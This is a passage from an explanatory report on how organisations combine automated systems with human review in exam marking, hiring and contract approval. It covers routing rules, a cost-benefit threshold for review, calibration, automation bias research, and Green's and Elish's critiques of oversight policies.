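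UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* takes the same approach to newer technology. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted the text in July 2024 to support the use of AI in international contracts, according to the UN Information Service (2024). Countries have to enact it before it binds anyone. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it, even if the result was unexpected. The law explicitly covers systems that may respond differently to the same input, as language models do.

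The Singapore case Quoine v B2C2 (2020) shows how harsh such attribution can be. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using software that nobody was watching. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside market prices. B2C2's programmer had set an extreme default price for use when market data was insufficient, and the software sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

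Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price, which made the contracts void. Under the law of mistake, this argument could succeed only if B2C2 had known about the buyers' mistake. Since software has no knowledge in the legal sense, the Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades. He had not set the price to exploit anyone's mistake, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance, one of the five judges, dissented. He thought that any reasonable trader who had seen the trades would have recognised an obvious error, and that the law should let Quoine reverse them.

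Article 8, an optional part of UNCITRAL's text, is closer to Lord Mance's view. Under it, a party may not rely on an action by the other party's system if the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action and the party relying on it knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. Suppose a buyer's software accepts a liability cap of £1 because of a misplaced decimal point. The supplier could hardly claim to believe the buyer meant it. But a cap of 6 months' fees is an ordinary commercial term, so a buyer whose software accepted it by mistake would almost certainly be bound by it.

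In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted standard terms that businesses can adopt when they let automated systems make contracts with each other. The European Law Institute has not yet approved them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that AI agents closed 98.9% of deals in simulated bargaining over supply contracts. The agents took about three rounds on average, while ideally rational negotiators would have needed little more than one. Once the cost of delay is included, the agents achieved only 66% of the possible value.

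Contract law generally does not require a human reviewer, so a company needs one mainly because someone must have the authority to commit its money and answer for any loss from the contract. Exam boards and employers, by contrast, may need a human reviewer because a regulator or the law requires one.

### When software can approve a contract

Automatic approval is sometimes reasonable, because a person can exercise final decision authority by setting limits in advance. The clearest case is a contract on the company's own template that the other side has signed without changes. An ordinary file comparison, without AI, can confirm that the wording is identical.

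Approval is also defensible if the other side has made only changes that the playbook already allows. A non-disclosure agreement might keep information secret for three years where the template has five. Before letting software accept such a change, a company should make sure that:

- someone with authority to sign these agreements has approved the rules in writing, including a limit on value and liability;
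- fixed rules make the comparison wherever possible, and any text that they do not recognise goes to a person;
- the software has been tested on past agreements, including some with conflicting clauses and some with text planted to mislead it; and
- lawyers regularly read a random sample of the agreements it has approved.

The cost of review also matters. Suppose one in 200 automatically approved contracts contains a harmful clause, and a junior lawyer would catch 84.5% of these clauses, the recall that Martin and colleagues measured. At $74 per contract, the company would spend about $17,500 on review for each harmful clause caught. That is probably too much for a routine non-disclosure agreement, where most mistakes cost little, but it would be cheap for a contract that could expose the company to a $1 million loss.

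The software contract with the 6-month cap should not go through automatically. The cap is below the fallback position, so nobody has accepted the risk in advance. Software can set out the £120,000 difference, the discount on offer and any other clauses that affect the cap for the finance director. The director can then accept the cap, ask for 12 months or look for another supplier.

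## Choosing which cases a person reviews

A company that lets software approve routine contracts still has to decide which contracts a lawyer sees. Exam boards and employers face the same choice. *Routing* is the rule that determines which cases go to a person and which go through on the machine's result. It can matter more than the reviewers' skill, because even an excellent lawyer cannot catch a harmful clause in a contract they never see.

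### Five ways to combine people and software

The International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers list five ways of combining automated and human marking in their 2025 guidelines, which Williamson quotes. All five have counterparts in hiring and contract review:

| Combination | Exam marking | Hiring | Contract review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated, no human review | Software marks every answer | Software rejects everyone below a set score | Software accepts every contract that meets the playbook |
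| Fully automated, some human review | An examiner checks some of the software's marks | A recruiter checks some of the software's rejections | A lawyer reads some of the contracts that software approved |
| Partially automated, some cases routed to a person | An examiner marks the answers that software handles badly | A recruiter assesses applicants whose CVs the software could not read reliably | A lawyer handles contracts with unfamiliar wording |
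| Combined | An examiner and software both mark every answer | A recruiter and software both rate every applicant | A lawyer and software both review every contract |
| Fully human | An examiner marks every answer | A recruiter assesses every applicant | A lawyer reviews every contract |

An automated mark stands unless the person reviewing it finds something wrong, but when the system routes an answer to a person for marking, that person's mark counts. Because Ofqual bans AI as the sole marker, exam boards in England can use only the last two combinations.

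New Jersey began using combined marking in about 2016, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. One person and one automated system marked each piece of writing, and a second person read it if the two marks were far apart. Williamson also lists designs that average the two marks, but averaging can hide a disagreement. If a recruiter gives an applicant 90 and the software gives 50, the average of 70 suggests a fairly good applicant, even though one of the two has probably missed something.

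In contract review, a company can instead keep every problem that either the lawyer or the software finds. At the recall Martin and colleagues measured, GPT-4 and a junior lawyer together would miss only about 1.4% of problems if they missed problems independently of each other. The real figure is probably higher, because some problems are hard for both to spot.

Fully human marking makes sense when the software has not yet been trained on the task. New Hampshire returned to it in 2024 because its software had not been trained on the state's new essay questions (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). The state planned to use that year's human marks to train the software for later years.

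### How Texas routes exam answers

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes routing on a very large scale. It covers the state's reading and writing tests, in which students gave 9.69 million written answers, from single rewritten sentences to essays. A scoring engine trained on human-marked answers scores all of them. The system then works through four steps:

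1. It gives zero to answers that fail a minimum requirement, such as blank answers, essays of fewer than nine words, and essays copied mostly from the reading passage. No person marks these.
2. It sends a random 10% or so of the remaining answers to a person.
3. It sends answers with unusual features to an expert marker.
4. It sends answers to a person if their confidence score is below the 10th percentile.

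The people who mark these answers do not see the engine's score, and their score is final. A second person marks a quarter of the short answers and all the essays that reach this stage, so the state can see how often two people agree.

| Reason for sending the answer to a person | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual answer | 222,471 | 2.3% |
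| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Total | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

The low-confidence share is above 10% because Texas used two versions of the engine. It trained the first on answers from earlier years and the second on answers from that spring. An answer went to a person if either version put it below the threshold.

The low-confidence route is meant to correct likely mistakes. On short answers, the engine matched the final human score 72.5% of the time in the low-confidence group, compared with 87.1% in the random sample, so the route did find answers that the engine scored less accurately. But people found these answers harder too, with two human markers agreeing on 78.9% of them, compared with 84.8% in the random sample.

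The route for unusual answers covers those that the engine has little basis for scoring. Some contain many words that were missing from the engine's training answers. Experts gave nearly all of these a zero, and the agency may stop sending them to people. Others received an odd-looking mark from the engine, such as a very short essay that scored above the minimum. Experts gave these essays marks across the whole scale, so human marking was much more useful for them.

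The random route measures how often the engine is wrong. It is an inefficient way to correct mistakes, because most of the answers it selects already have the right score. But only a random sample can measure the error rate, because every answer has the same chance of selection. If Texas had looked only at low-confidence short answers, it would have concluded that the engine and people disagreed 27.5% of the time, when the rate in the random sample was 12.9%. People raised more than 13,300 reading scores through rescoring requests in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), but these requests cannot measure the error rate either, because schools choose which answers to challenge.

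The random sample also lets the state compare groups of students. The engine met the agency's standards for every group on all but one grade 10 question, where it fell short for boys and for students still learning English. If the engine stops matching human markers closely enough, the state pauses scoring, retrains it and rescores the affected answers, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*.

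However, the random sample excludes essays that automatically received a zero, which made up about 10% of the total. If the anti-copying rule wrongly gives a zero to a student who quoted the passage at length, people reviewing the sample will not see the error.

Routing can also be unfair to individual students, because people and software may apply slightly different criteria, as Williamson warns. On one grade 3 question worth two marks, the engine gave the random sample of answers an average of 0.91 marks, while people gave the same answers an average of 0.81. A child whose answer went to a person could therefore expect about a tenth of a mark less than if the engine had scored it.

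### New Jersey's check near the pass mark

New Jersey introduced new state tests in 2026, scored by Cambium Assessment, the company that built the Texas engine. Software scores most of the writing, and people review answers that the system flags as "unusual" or "borderline". Government Technology reports that Cambium's proposal assumed people would mark 25% of all answers.

New Jersey adds a check for students close to the pass mark, according to the state Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Another person reads a student's essay if the student is within two points of passing and the essay received the lowest possible score on both writing scales. On the high school graduation test, where the pass mark is 450, being within two points means scoring 448 or 449.

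This combination is well chosen because a student who nearly passes despite the lowest possible writing scores must have done fairly well in reading. The writing scores may well be wrong, and a small correction could change the result. But the check is very narrow. A student with 449 whose essay scored one point above the minimum gets no automatic second reading, even if the essay deserved a much higher score.

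### When a review is worth its cost

Texas and New Jersey both planned for people to mark about a quarter of the answers. A fixed share makes it easier to plan staffing, but it does not show whether reviewing a particular answer is worthwhile. That depends on five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the machine's result is right;
- *d*, the share of the machine's errors that a reviewer fixes;
- *f*, the share of correct results that a reviewer spoils;
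- *L*, the cost of a wrong result; and
- *c*, the cost of the review.

Without a review, the expected loss is the chance of an error times its cost:

(1 − p)L

With a review, some of the machine's errors remain, the reviewer adds new ones, and the organisation pays for the reviewer's time:

(1 − p)(1 − d)L + pfL + c

Review is worthwhile when the second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

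(1 − p)dL − pfL > c

The first term is the value of the errors that the reviewer fixes, and the second is the cost of those the reviewer creates. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p < (d − c/L) / (d + f)

Suppose a reviewer fixes 70% of errors and spoils 1% of correct results, a wrong result costs £400, and a review costs £8. The organisation should then review every case in which the machine's chance of being right is below the threshold of (0.7 − 0.02) / 0.71, or about 96%. At 90%, a review saves £24.40 on average (£28.00 from fixed errors minus £3.60 from spoiled results), about three times its cost. At 98%, it saves only £1.68.

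The threshold changes with the reviewer and the stakes:

| Change to the example | Review if the machine's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| A wrong result costs £4,000 | 98% |
| A wrong result costs £40 | 70% |
| The reviewer fixes only 30% of errors | 90% |
| The reviewer spoils 5% of correct results | 91% |

High stakes alone don't justify having a person review every case. However large L gets, the threshold never rises above d / (d + f), which is 98.6% in this example. Above that, review does more harm than good even if it is free. If the machine gets 995 of 1,000 cases right, the reviewer will fix three or four errors and create about ten.

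The rule has two weaknesses in practice. First, it treats d and f as fixed, but the Texas results suggest that people are less reliable on the cases that are hard for software, which are the ones they review under the rule. An organisation should therefore measure d and f on difficult cases. Second, the organisation pays c, while the student or applicant may bear most of L. An employer that counts only its own losses will review too few rejections.

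### Calibration and confident mistakes

To use the rule, an organisation needs to know p for each case. A confidence score can stand in for p only if it is well calibrated, so that the machine's result is right in about 90% of the cases with a score of 90%. An organisation can check the calibration by grouping cases by confidence score and having people judge a random sample from each group without seeing the machine's result.

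The Texas confidence scores are percentiles, which only rank answers against one another. The 10th percentile marks off the least certain tenth of answers whether the engine gets 60% or 99% of them right. This keeps the amount of human marking predictable, but the state would have to look up the engine's accuracy at each percentile before applying the rule.

Suppose a company checks 1,000 contracts that its software has reviewed and finds the following:

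| Confidence score | Contracts | Share that are right | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 94% | 48 |
| 90% | 150 | 88% | 18 |
| 70% | 50 | 60% | 20 |

If the company sends every contract with a score below 96% to a lawyer, the lawyer will see 200 contracts containing 38 errors. The other 48 errors are in contracts that scored 99% and go through without review. If the scores had been calibrated, those contracts would have contained only 8 errors.

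The company can correct the scores by treating 99% as 94%. All 1,000 contracts then fall below the threshold, so under the rule the company has to review every one. After recalibrating, the company knows how many of the 800 contracts are wrong, but not which ones. Even perfectly calibrated scores can be useless for choosing which contracts to review. For example, software that is right 90% of the time could give every contract a score of 90%.

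In Texas, too, most disagreements between the engine and people seem to involve answers with higher confidence scores. About 19 of every 100 short answers fell below the confidence threshold, including some that the random sample had already sent to a person. At a disagreement rate of 27.5%, these account for about 5 of the 13 disagreements in every 100 answers, and the other 8 involve answers above the threshold. Some of those 8 may be mistakes by the human marker, but raising the threshold would be an inefficient way to find the rest, because it would also send people many answers that the engine had scored correctly.

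Software makes mistakes with high confidence when it has learned a wrong pattern or when its input looks normal but is wrong, for example because a transcription tool corrected a student's arithmetic.

Errors that human markers share with the engine are even harder to find. Texas trained its confidence model to predict whether the engine's score would match a human score, so if both the engine and the markers overrate long essays, the confidence score will be high. Checking the random sample will not reveal the problem either, because the human score is the standard for that check.

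### Confidence, boundaries and consequences

An organisation can also choose cases by how close they are to a grade boundary or cut-off, or by how serious the consequences of an error would be. A confidence threshold selects cases with a low p in the rule, while these two methods select cases with a high L.

| Cases that go to a person | Useful when | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Confidence scores separate right results from wrong ones | Confident mistakes |
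| Near a boundary or cut-off | Errors are small and only the grade or shortlist matters | Large errors far from the boundary |
| Serious consequence, such as every rejection | One kind of error does much more harm than the other | The other kind of error, such as undeserved passes |
| Random sample | The organisation needs to know the overall error rate | Most individual errors |

Boundary review works better for long exams than for short ones like AlGhamdi's, where the bands around the boundaries covered most of the papers. It can also miss large errors, such as a paper that deserved 70 but got 20 because the scanner lost a page, when the pass mark is 50.

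In hiring, a review of applicants just below the cut-off will find some who belong on the shortlist, but it will miss a good applicant who scored far lower because the software misread their CV. In contract review, closeness to the limit matters less. A liability cap of 11 months' fees breaches a 12-month minimum just as clearly as a cap of 6 months' fees, and software can make that comparison exactly. It makes more sense to choose contracts for review by how much the company could lose.

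Consequence-based review treats a wrong fail differently from a wrong pass. Government Technology reports that Steve Beatty, president of New Jersey's largest teachers' union, wants a person to reassess the writing of any student who fails the AI-scored sections. This approach would have worked well for the thermodynamics exams that GPT-4 marked, where only the passes were reliable.

An employer can use the review rule to judge when checking every rejection is justified. Suppose the employer loses £400 by rejecting a suitable applicant but only £50 by interviewing an unsuitable one, and the reviewer is as good as before. When the software rejects someone, a wrong rejection costs £400 and a reviewer's wrong decision to overturn it costs £50, so the employer should review the rejection if the software has less than a 97% chance of being right. When the software accepts someone, the costs are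 reversed and the threshold falls to 69%.

Reviewing all 9,500 rejections at £8 each would cost £76,000. The employer could first have recruiters assess a random 500 without seeing the software's result. If they agree with 90% of the rejections, reviewing all 9,500 is worth the money. If they agree with 99%, the employer should review only the rejections that are more likely to be wrong, such as those of applicants with foreign qualifications or gaps in the extracted data. Recruiters' agreement is an imperfect standard because the employer doesn't see how rejected applicants would have performed in the job.

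If an employer has recruiters review only rejections, they also know that the software rejected every application they see, even if its scores are hidden. To get the independent judgement that Texas gets from its markers, the employer would have to mix in some applications that the software accepted.

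## What people do when they review a machine's recommendation

Routing determines which cases a person reviews, but the review corrects an error only if the reviewer notices it. The worked example of the review rule assumed that reviewers fix 70% of the machine's errors, but some fix far fewer. An organisation can easily believe that a person is making the decisions when reviewers are simply accepting the machine's recommendations.

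### Employers who thought a person was deciding

Most of the employers that the ICO examined for its 2026 report thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions. They required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates for the next stage by hand. But the employers could not consistently show what stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

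In the ICO's case of the manager who only glances at "red" candidates, one process contains both human and solely automated decisions. Suppose 300 people apply for a job:

| Score | Applicants | What the manager does | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 60 | Reads every answer | The manager's judgement |
| Amber | 90 | Reads 30 applications and rejects the other 60 unread | The manager's judgement for 30, the score for 60 |
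| Red | 150 | Glances at the score and rejects | The score |

The software will record that a manager acted on all 300 applications, although the manager considered only 90. By the ICO's reasoning, the rejections of the other 210 were solely automated. Reading the green applications first is a sensible way to use limited time, but the employer is wrong to describe the rejections of unread applications as human decisions.

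In the ICO's contrasting example, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score and answers, can consult other material such as CVs, and weighs the tool's recommendation before deciding. Choosing the scoring weights beforehand does not count as human involvement, because it happens long before anyone decides on a particular applicant. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals in which 37% automated rejections entirely.

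### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The *override rate*, the share of recommendations that an employer's managers change, is very weak evidence of whether they really review the scores. If the software is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer will override only 1% of its recommendations, but a careless reviewer might also override 1%.

A better test uses cases with known answers. Suppose an organisation takes 1,000 past cases on which experts agree, and shows reviewers the right recommendation in 900 of them and a wrong one in 100. A reviewer who overturns 30 of the 100 wrong recommendations catches 30% of the errors. The override rate cannot show this, as a comparison of two reviewers makes clear:

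| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overturned, out of 100 | 30 | 5 |
| Right recommendations overturned, out of 900 | 0 | 25 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Errors remaining | 70 | 120 |

Reviewer B leaves more errors than having no reviewer would. In the review rule, B's *d* is 5% and *f* is about 2.8%, so B does harm whenever the software is right more than about 64% of the time.

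A test of human review should also have reviewers judge a similar set of cases without any recommendation. If they catch 30% of the software's errors when they see its result, but would have got 60% of those cases right alone, the recommendation is misleading them. If they do equally badly alone, they need more skill or better information. For marks, the test should also measure how far reviewers move the result. An examiner who raises a mark from 5 to 6 when the right mark is 8 has overridden the machine but corrected only a third of the error.

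The planted errors must also include subtle ones. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted citation errors into legal briefs and had AI systems look for them. The systems reliably found cases that did not exist, but they did not reliably find wrong page references or misrepresented content. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. People may miss different kinds of errors, but a test that uses only obvious errors will overstate their accuracy too.

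A handful of planted errors is too few to measure a reviewer's catch rate reliably. A reviewer who catches 3 out of 10 could have a true catch rate from about 7% to 65%, while catching 30 out of 100 narrows the range to about 21% to 40%. Reviewers may also look harder if every tenth case contains an error, so it is better to spread the planted cases thinly over several months of normal work. Staff should know that such tests happen, and the organisation must make sure that no planted result reaches a real student or applicant.

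### Why reviewers agree with a wrong recommendation

A low catch rate can have several causes, which call for different remedies. One is *anchoring*, in which a number on the screen pulls the reviewer's own estimate towards it. Psychologists measure the pull as the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

If an examiner would have given an essay 12 marks, sees that the software gave 18, and settles on 15, the weight given to the advice is 3/6, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the examiner ignored the advice, and 1 means the examiner adopted it completely.

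Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied anchoring in 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, once alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimates influenced their final answers almost as much as their own earlier estimates did. Their performance improved overall, so anchoring is not always a mistake, but it does harm when people give bad advice as much weight as good advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that giving advice a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own judgement.

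In *automation bias*, the reviewer goes further and follows the machine against other available evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that result. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, as when a lawyer accepts the software's wrong reading of a liability cap. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the software did not flag it. Rosbach and colleagues counted only the clearest errors of commission, in which an expert who had answered correctly without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing its estimate. They found a rate of about 7%, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier studies in other medical fields.

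Reviewers may also stop searching for other evidence. Skitka and colleagues found in 1999 that flight crews cross-checked less when automation was present, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task and were less likely to correct wrong ones if doing so took extra effort. A hiring manager who has to open another window to read an applicant's answers faces a similar obstacle, and putting the answers beside the score would remove it.

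Time pressure makes independent checking harder still. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research on aviation, medicine and the military, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people were especially likely to skip such checks when their mental workload was high. When Rosbach and colleagues imposed a time limit, the experts relied more on the AI. Their errors of commission were no more frequent, but they were larger. Results elsewhere are mixed, and in some studies people relied on automation less when they were in a hurry.

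Finally, a reviewer may notice an error and leave it uncorrected for fear of blame. The employer seldom discovers that a recruiter rejected a good applicant, but a recruiter who overrides a low score has to explain the decision if the new employee does badly, so agreeing with the score is safer for the recruiter even when it is worse for the employer. There is less direct evidence for this mechanism than for the others, because volunteers in an experiment have no job to lose, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability.

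People can also trust a machine too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's predictions. The radiologists put too little weight on the predictions and did not improve on average. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would have made this problem worse.

### Teachers who distrusted AI but kept its harsh marks

The best evidence from education comes from a randomised experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct, so the teacher could easily work out the right mark. The right mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, so the given mark was either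 too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that the mark came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI system.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that when teachers reviewed a harsh mark, their final mark was 22% further from the right one if the harsh mark was attributed to AI rather than a colleague. For example, if teachers left a colleague's harsh mark 1 point too low on average, they would leave the AI's about 1.2 points too low. For lenient marks, the source made no significant difference.

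The teachers deferred to AI even though they rated it as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and most did not want to use it for marking. They seemed to take a harsh mark as a sign that the system was rigorous and a lenient one as a sign that it was incompetent. The effect was strongest among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, so familiarity with AI does not reliably prevent it.

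The experiment isolates the effect of the label well because everything else was identical. It is less useful for estimating the size of the problem in real marking, because each teacher marked only one exercise, without time pressure, and with a list that showed the answer. If teachers sometimes leave an error uncorrected under those conditions, they may well miss more when nobody has told them which parts are right, though a harder task might also make them think more for themselves.

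### Choosing applicants with biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct an AI system's racial bias when they choose applicants. They analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios across 16 jobs, completed by 528 people in the United States. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, of whom two were White and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to favour one racial group.

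Participants first chose without AI, and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on the preferences of three real language models. The table shows how often participants favoured White candidates for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner:

| AI recommendations | AI favours White candidates | Participants favour White candidates |
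|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them. Hiring experience made no clear difference, although most participants had little of it.

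These results do not show that people abandoned their own better judgement. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so a participant had no strong reason to leave out any particular one, and a recommendation is a reasonable way to break a tie. The bias appeared only across many choices, so a participant could hardly see it in one list of five candidates. Kyra Wilson, quoted in HR Dive, concluded that people accept an AI's biases unless the biases are obvious. Employers should therefore look for this kind of bias in statistics on hundreds of recommendations, rather than rely on managers to notice it.

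Evidence from real recruitment is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared candidate lists from a recruitment platform where recruiters could search CVs themselves, let AI match candidates to jobs, or combine the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from AI alone, and more human deliberation led to fairer lists. Recruiters who search themselves form their own view of who is suitable, which Wilson and colleagues' participants had little time to do.

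### Law students who checked citations

AI advice can also make reviewers considerably better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines cases in which a court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. These cases get little scrutiny. In an audit of 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had approved, 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that warranted a smaller judgment, and 32% needed other corrections before judgment.

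Researchers built an assistant that checks each case against the legal requirements and cites the documents behind each recommendation. In a controlled study, 66 law students reviewed cases with and without it. For requirements that took a long search through documents to check, the assistant cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

The citations probably explain much of the difference between this study and the hiring experiment. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A student who reads that a document on page 12 proves the debt can check that page, while a manager who sees a fit score of 58 has no source to check. The legal requirements could also largely be judged objectively, whereas the choice between four good applicants had no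 right answer.

### Whether people improve on the machine

Single experiments can mislead, so pooling them helps. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared performance using *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

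The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detect fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

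In both tasks, participants saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. In the bird task, the AI made 27 errors in every 100 cases, and participants must have fixed at least 17 of them. In the hotel review task, they introduced more errors than they fixed. If they fixed 8 of the AI's 27 errors, for instance, they must have changed 12 right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

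Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the losses have persisted with generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies published in 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction, which gave some hope that the losses were disappearing. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also covered AI alone, they again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. But the overall pattern matches the earlier analysis, which people carried out on an almost entirely different set of studies.

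People working with AI can still do better than either people or AI alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 24 percentage points on average, and that people working with it outperformed GPT-4o alone. The gains came from people who actively questioned the model and checked its errors. Working with AI may also suit creating something better than deciding between options. In a randomised trial by Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) with 354 undergraduates and 1,366 essays, AI-mediated feedback improved students' revisions, with an effect size of 0.5.

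The right comparison depends on whether an organisation is allowed to automate the task. An English exam board is not allowed to let AI mark alone, so it should ask whether examiners do better with AI than without it, and on average they do. A company that is allowed to automate a contract check should ask whether having its lawyers review the software's output gives better results than the software alone. As models improve, more tasks will probably resemble the hotel reviews, where giving a person the final decision makes the result worse.

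The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task. This link may not be causal, but it supports giving people and AI the work each does best. For example, software could check a liability cap and the finance director could decide whether to accept it.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. The policies ask people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which, on the evidence, they mostly cannot do. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and make it easier for agencies to adopt algorithms that would otherwise look too dangerous. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee assigned to oversee the algorithm.

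Suppose an employer rejects applicants using a fit score that is no better than chance. Few people would defend this if no one reviewed the results. If the employer meets a human-review rule by adding a manager who approves 99% of the results, the score is just as bad and applicants are no better protected, but the employer can now deflect criticism by saying that a person makes every decision.

Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green has also pointed to a more ordinary problem, that overseers have tight schedules and many cases.

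The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. The law students and the recruiters on the real platform could, and people were better than the AI in many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Green's argument is therefore strong against untested oversight, but it doesn't count against oversight that has passed a test, such as catching deliberately planted errors. Green's proposal is consistent with this, since it calls for evidence rather than a ban on human review.

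A version of Green's objection also applies to the proposal. If a public body approves an algorithm because of a vendor's misleading trial, the approval will legitimise a bad system just as a manager's signature does. Private employers have no voters to consult, so someone else, such as a regulator or the workers' representatives, would have to examine the evidence.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

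In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the nearest human operator, who was supposed to be watching the technology, can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, although the plant's designers had left out the indicator and its managers had ignored earlier trouble with clogged filters. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system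 had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, but attention soon turned to the safety driver.

A hiring manager who has one afternoon to review 300 applications, each with an unexplained score, is in a similar position. The manager's name is on every rejection, but other people chose the software, the deadline and the number of applications.

However, the operators did make mistakes, as Elish acknowledges, and the Uber driver may have been looking at a phone. Limited control reduces a person's blame but does not remove it. Elish also gives a counterexample from the mid-1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer, not the technicians. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had spent months studying the causes before the story became public.

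Elish expects misplaced blame mainly just after a highly publicised accident. A scandal on exam results day would qualify. A wrongly rejected job applicant makes no headlines, so in hiring it is more likely that nobody is blamed. Elish writes about public perceptions rather than legal liability. Liability usually falls on the organisation, but a manager can lose a job or a reputation without being sued.

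### Remedies and the evidence for them

The best-supported remedy for anchoring is to have people judge a case before they see the machine's result. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Judging first also makes reviewers look at the evidence, because they cannot answer without it. The software should save the first judgement, so that the organisation can see how often reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one. But this method takes about as long as reviewing without AI, so it suits difficult cases and random samples better than a pool of 10,000 job applications.

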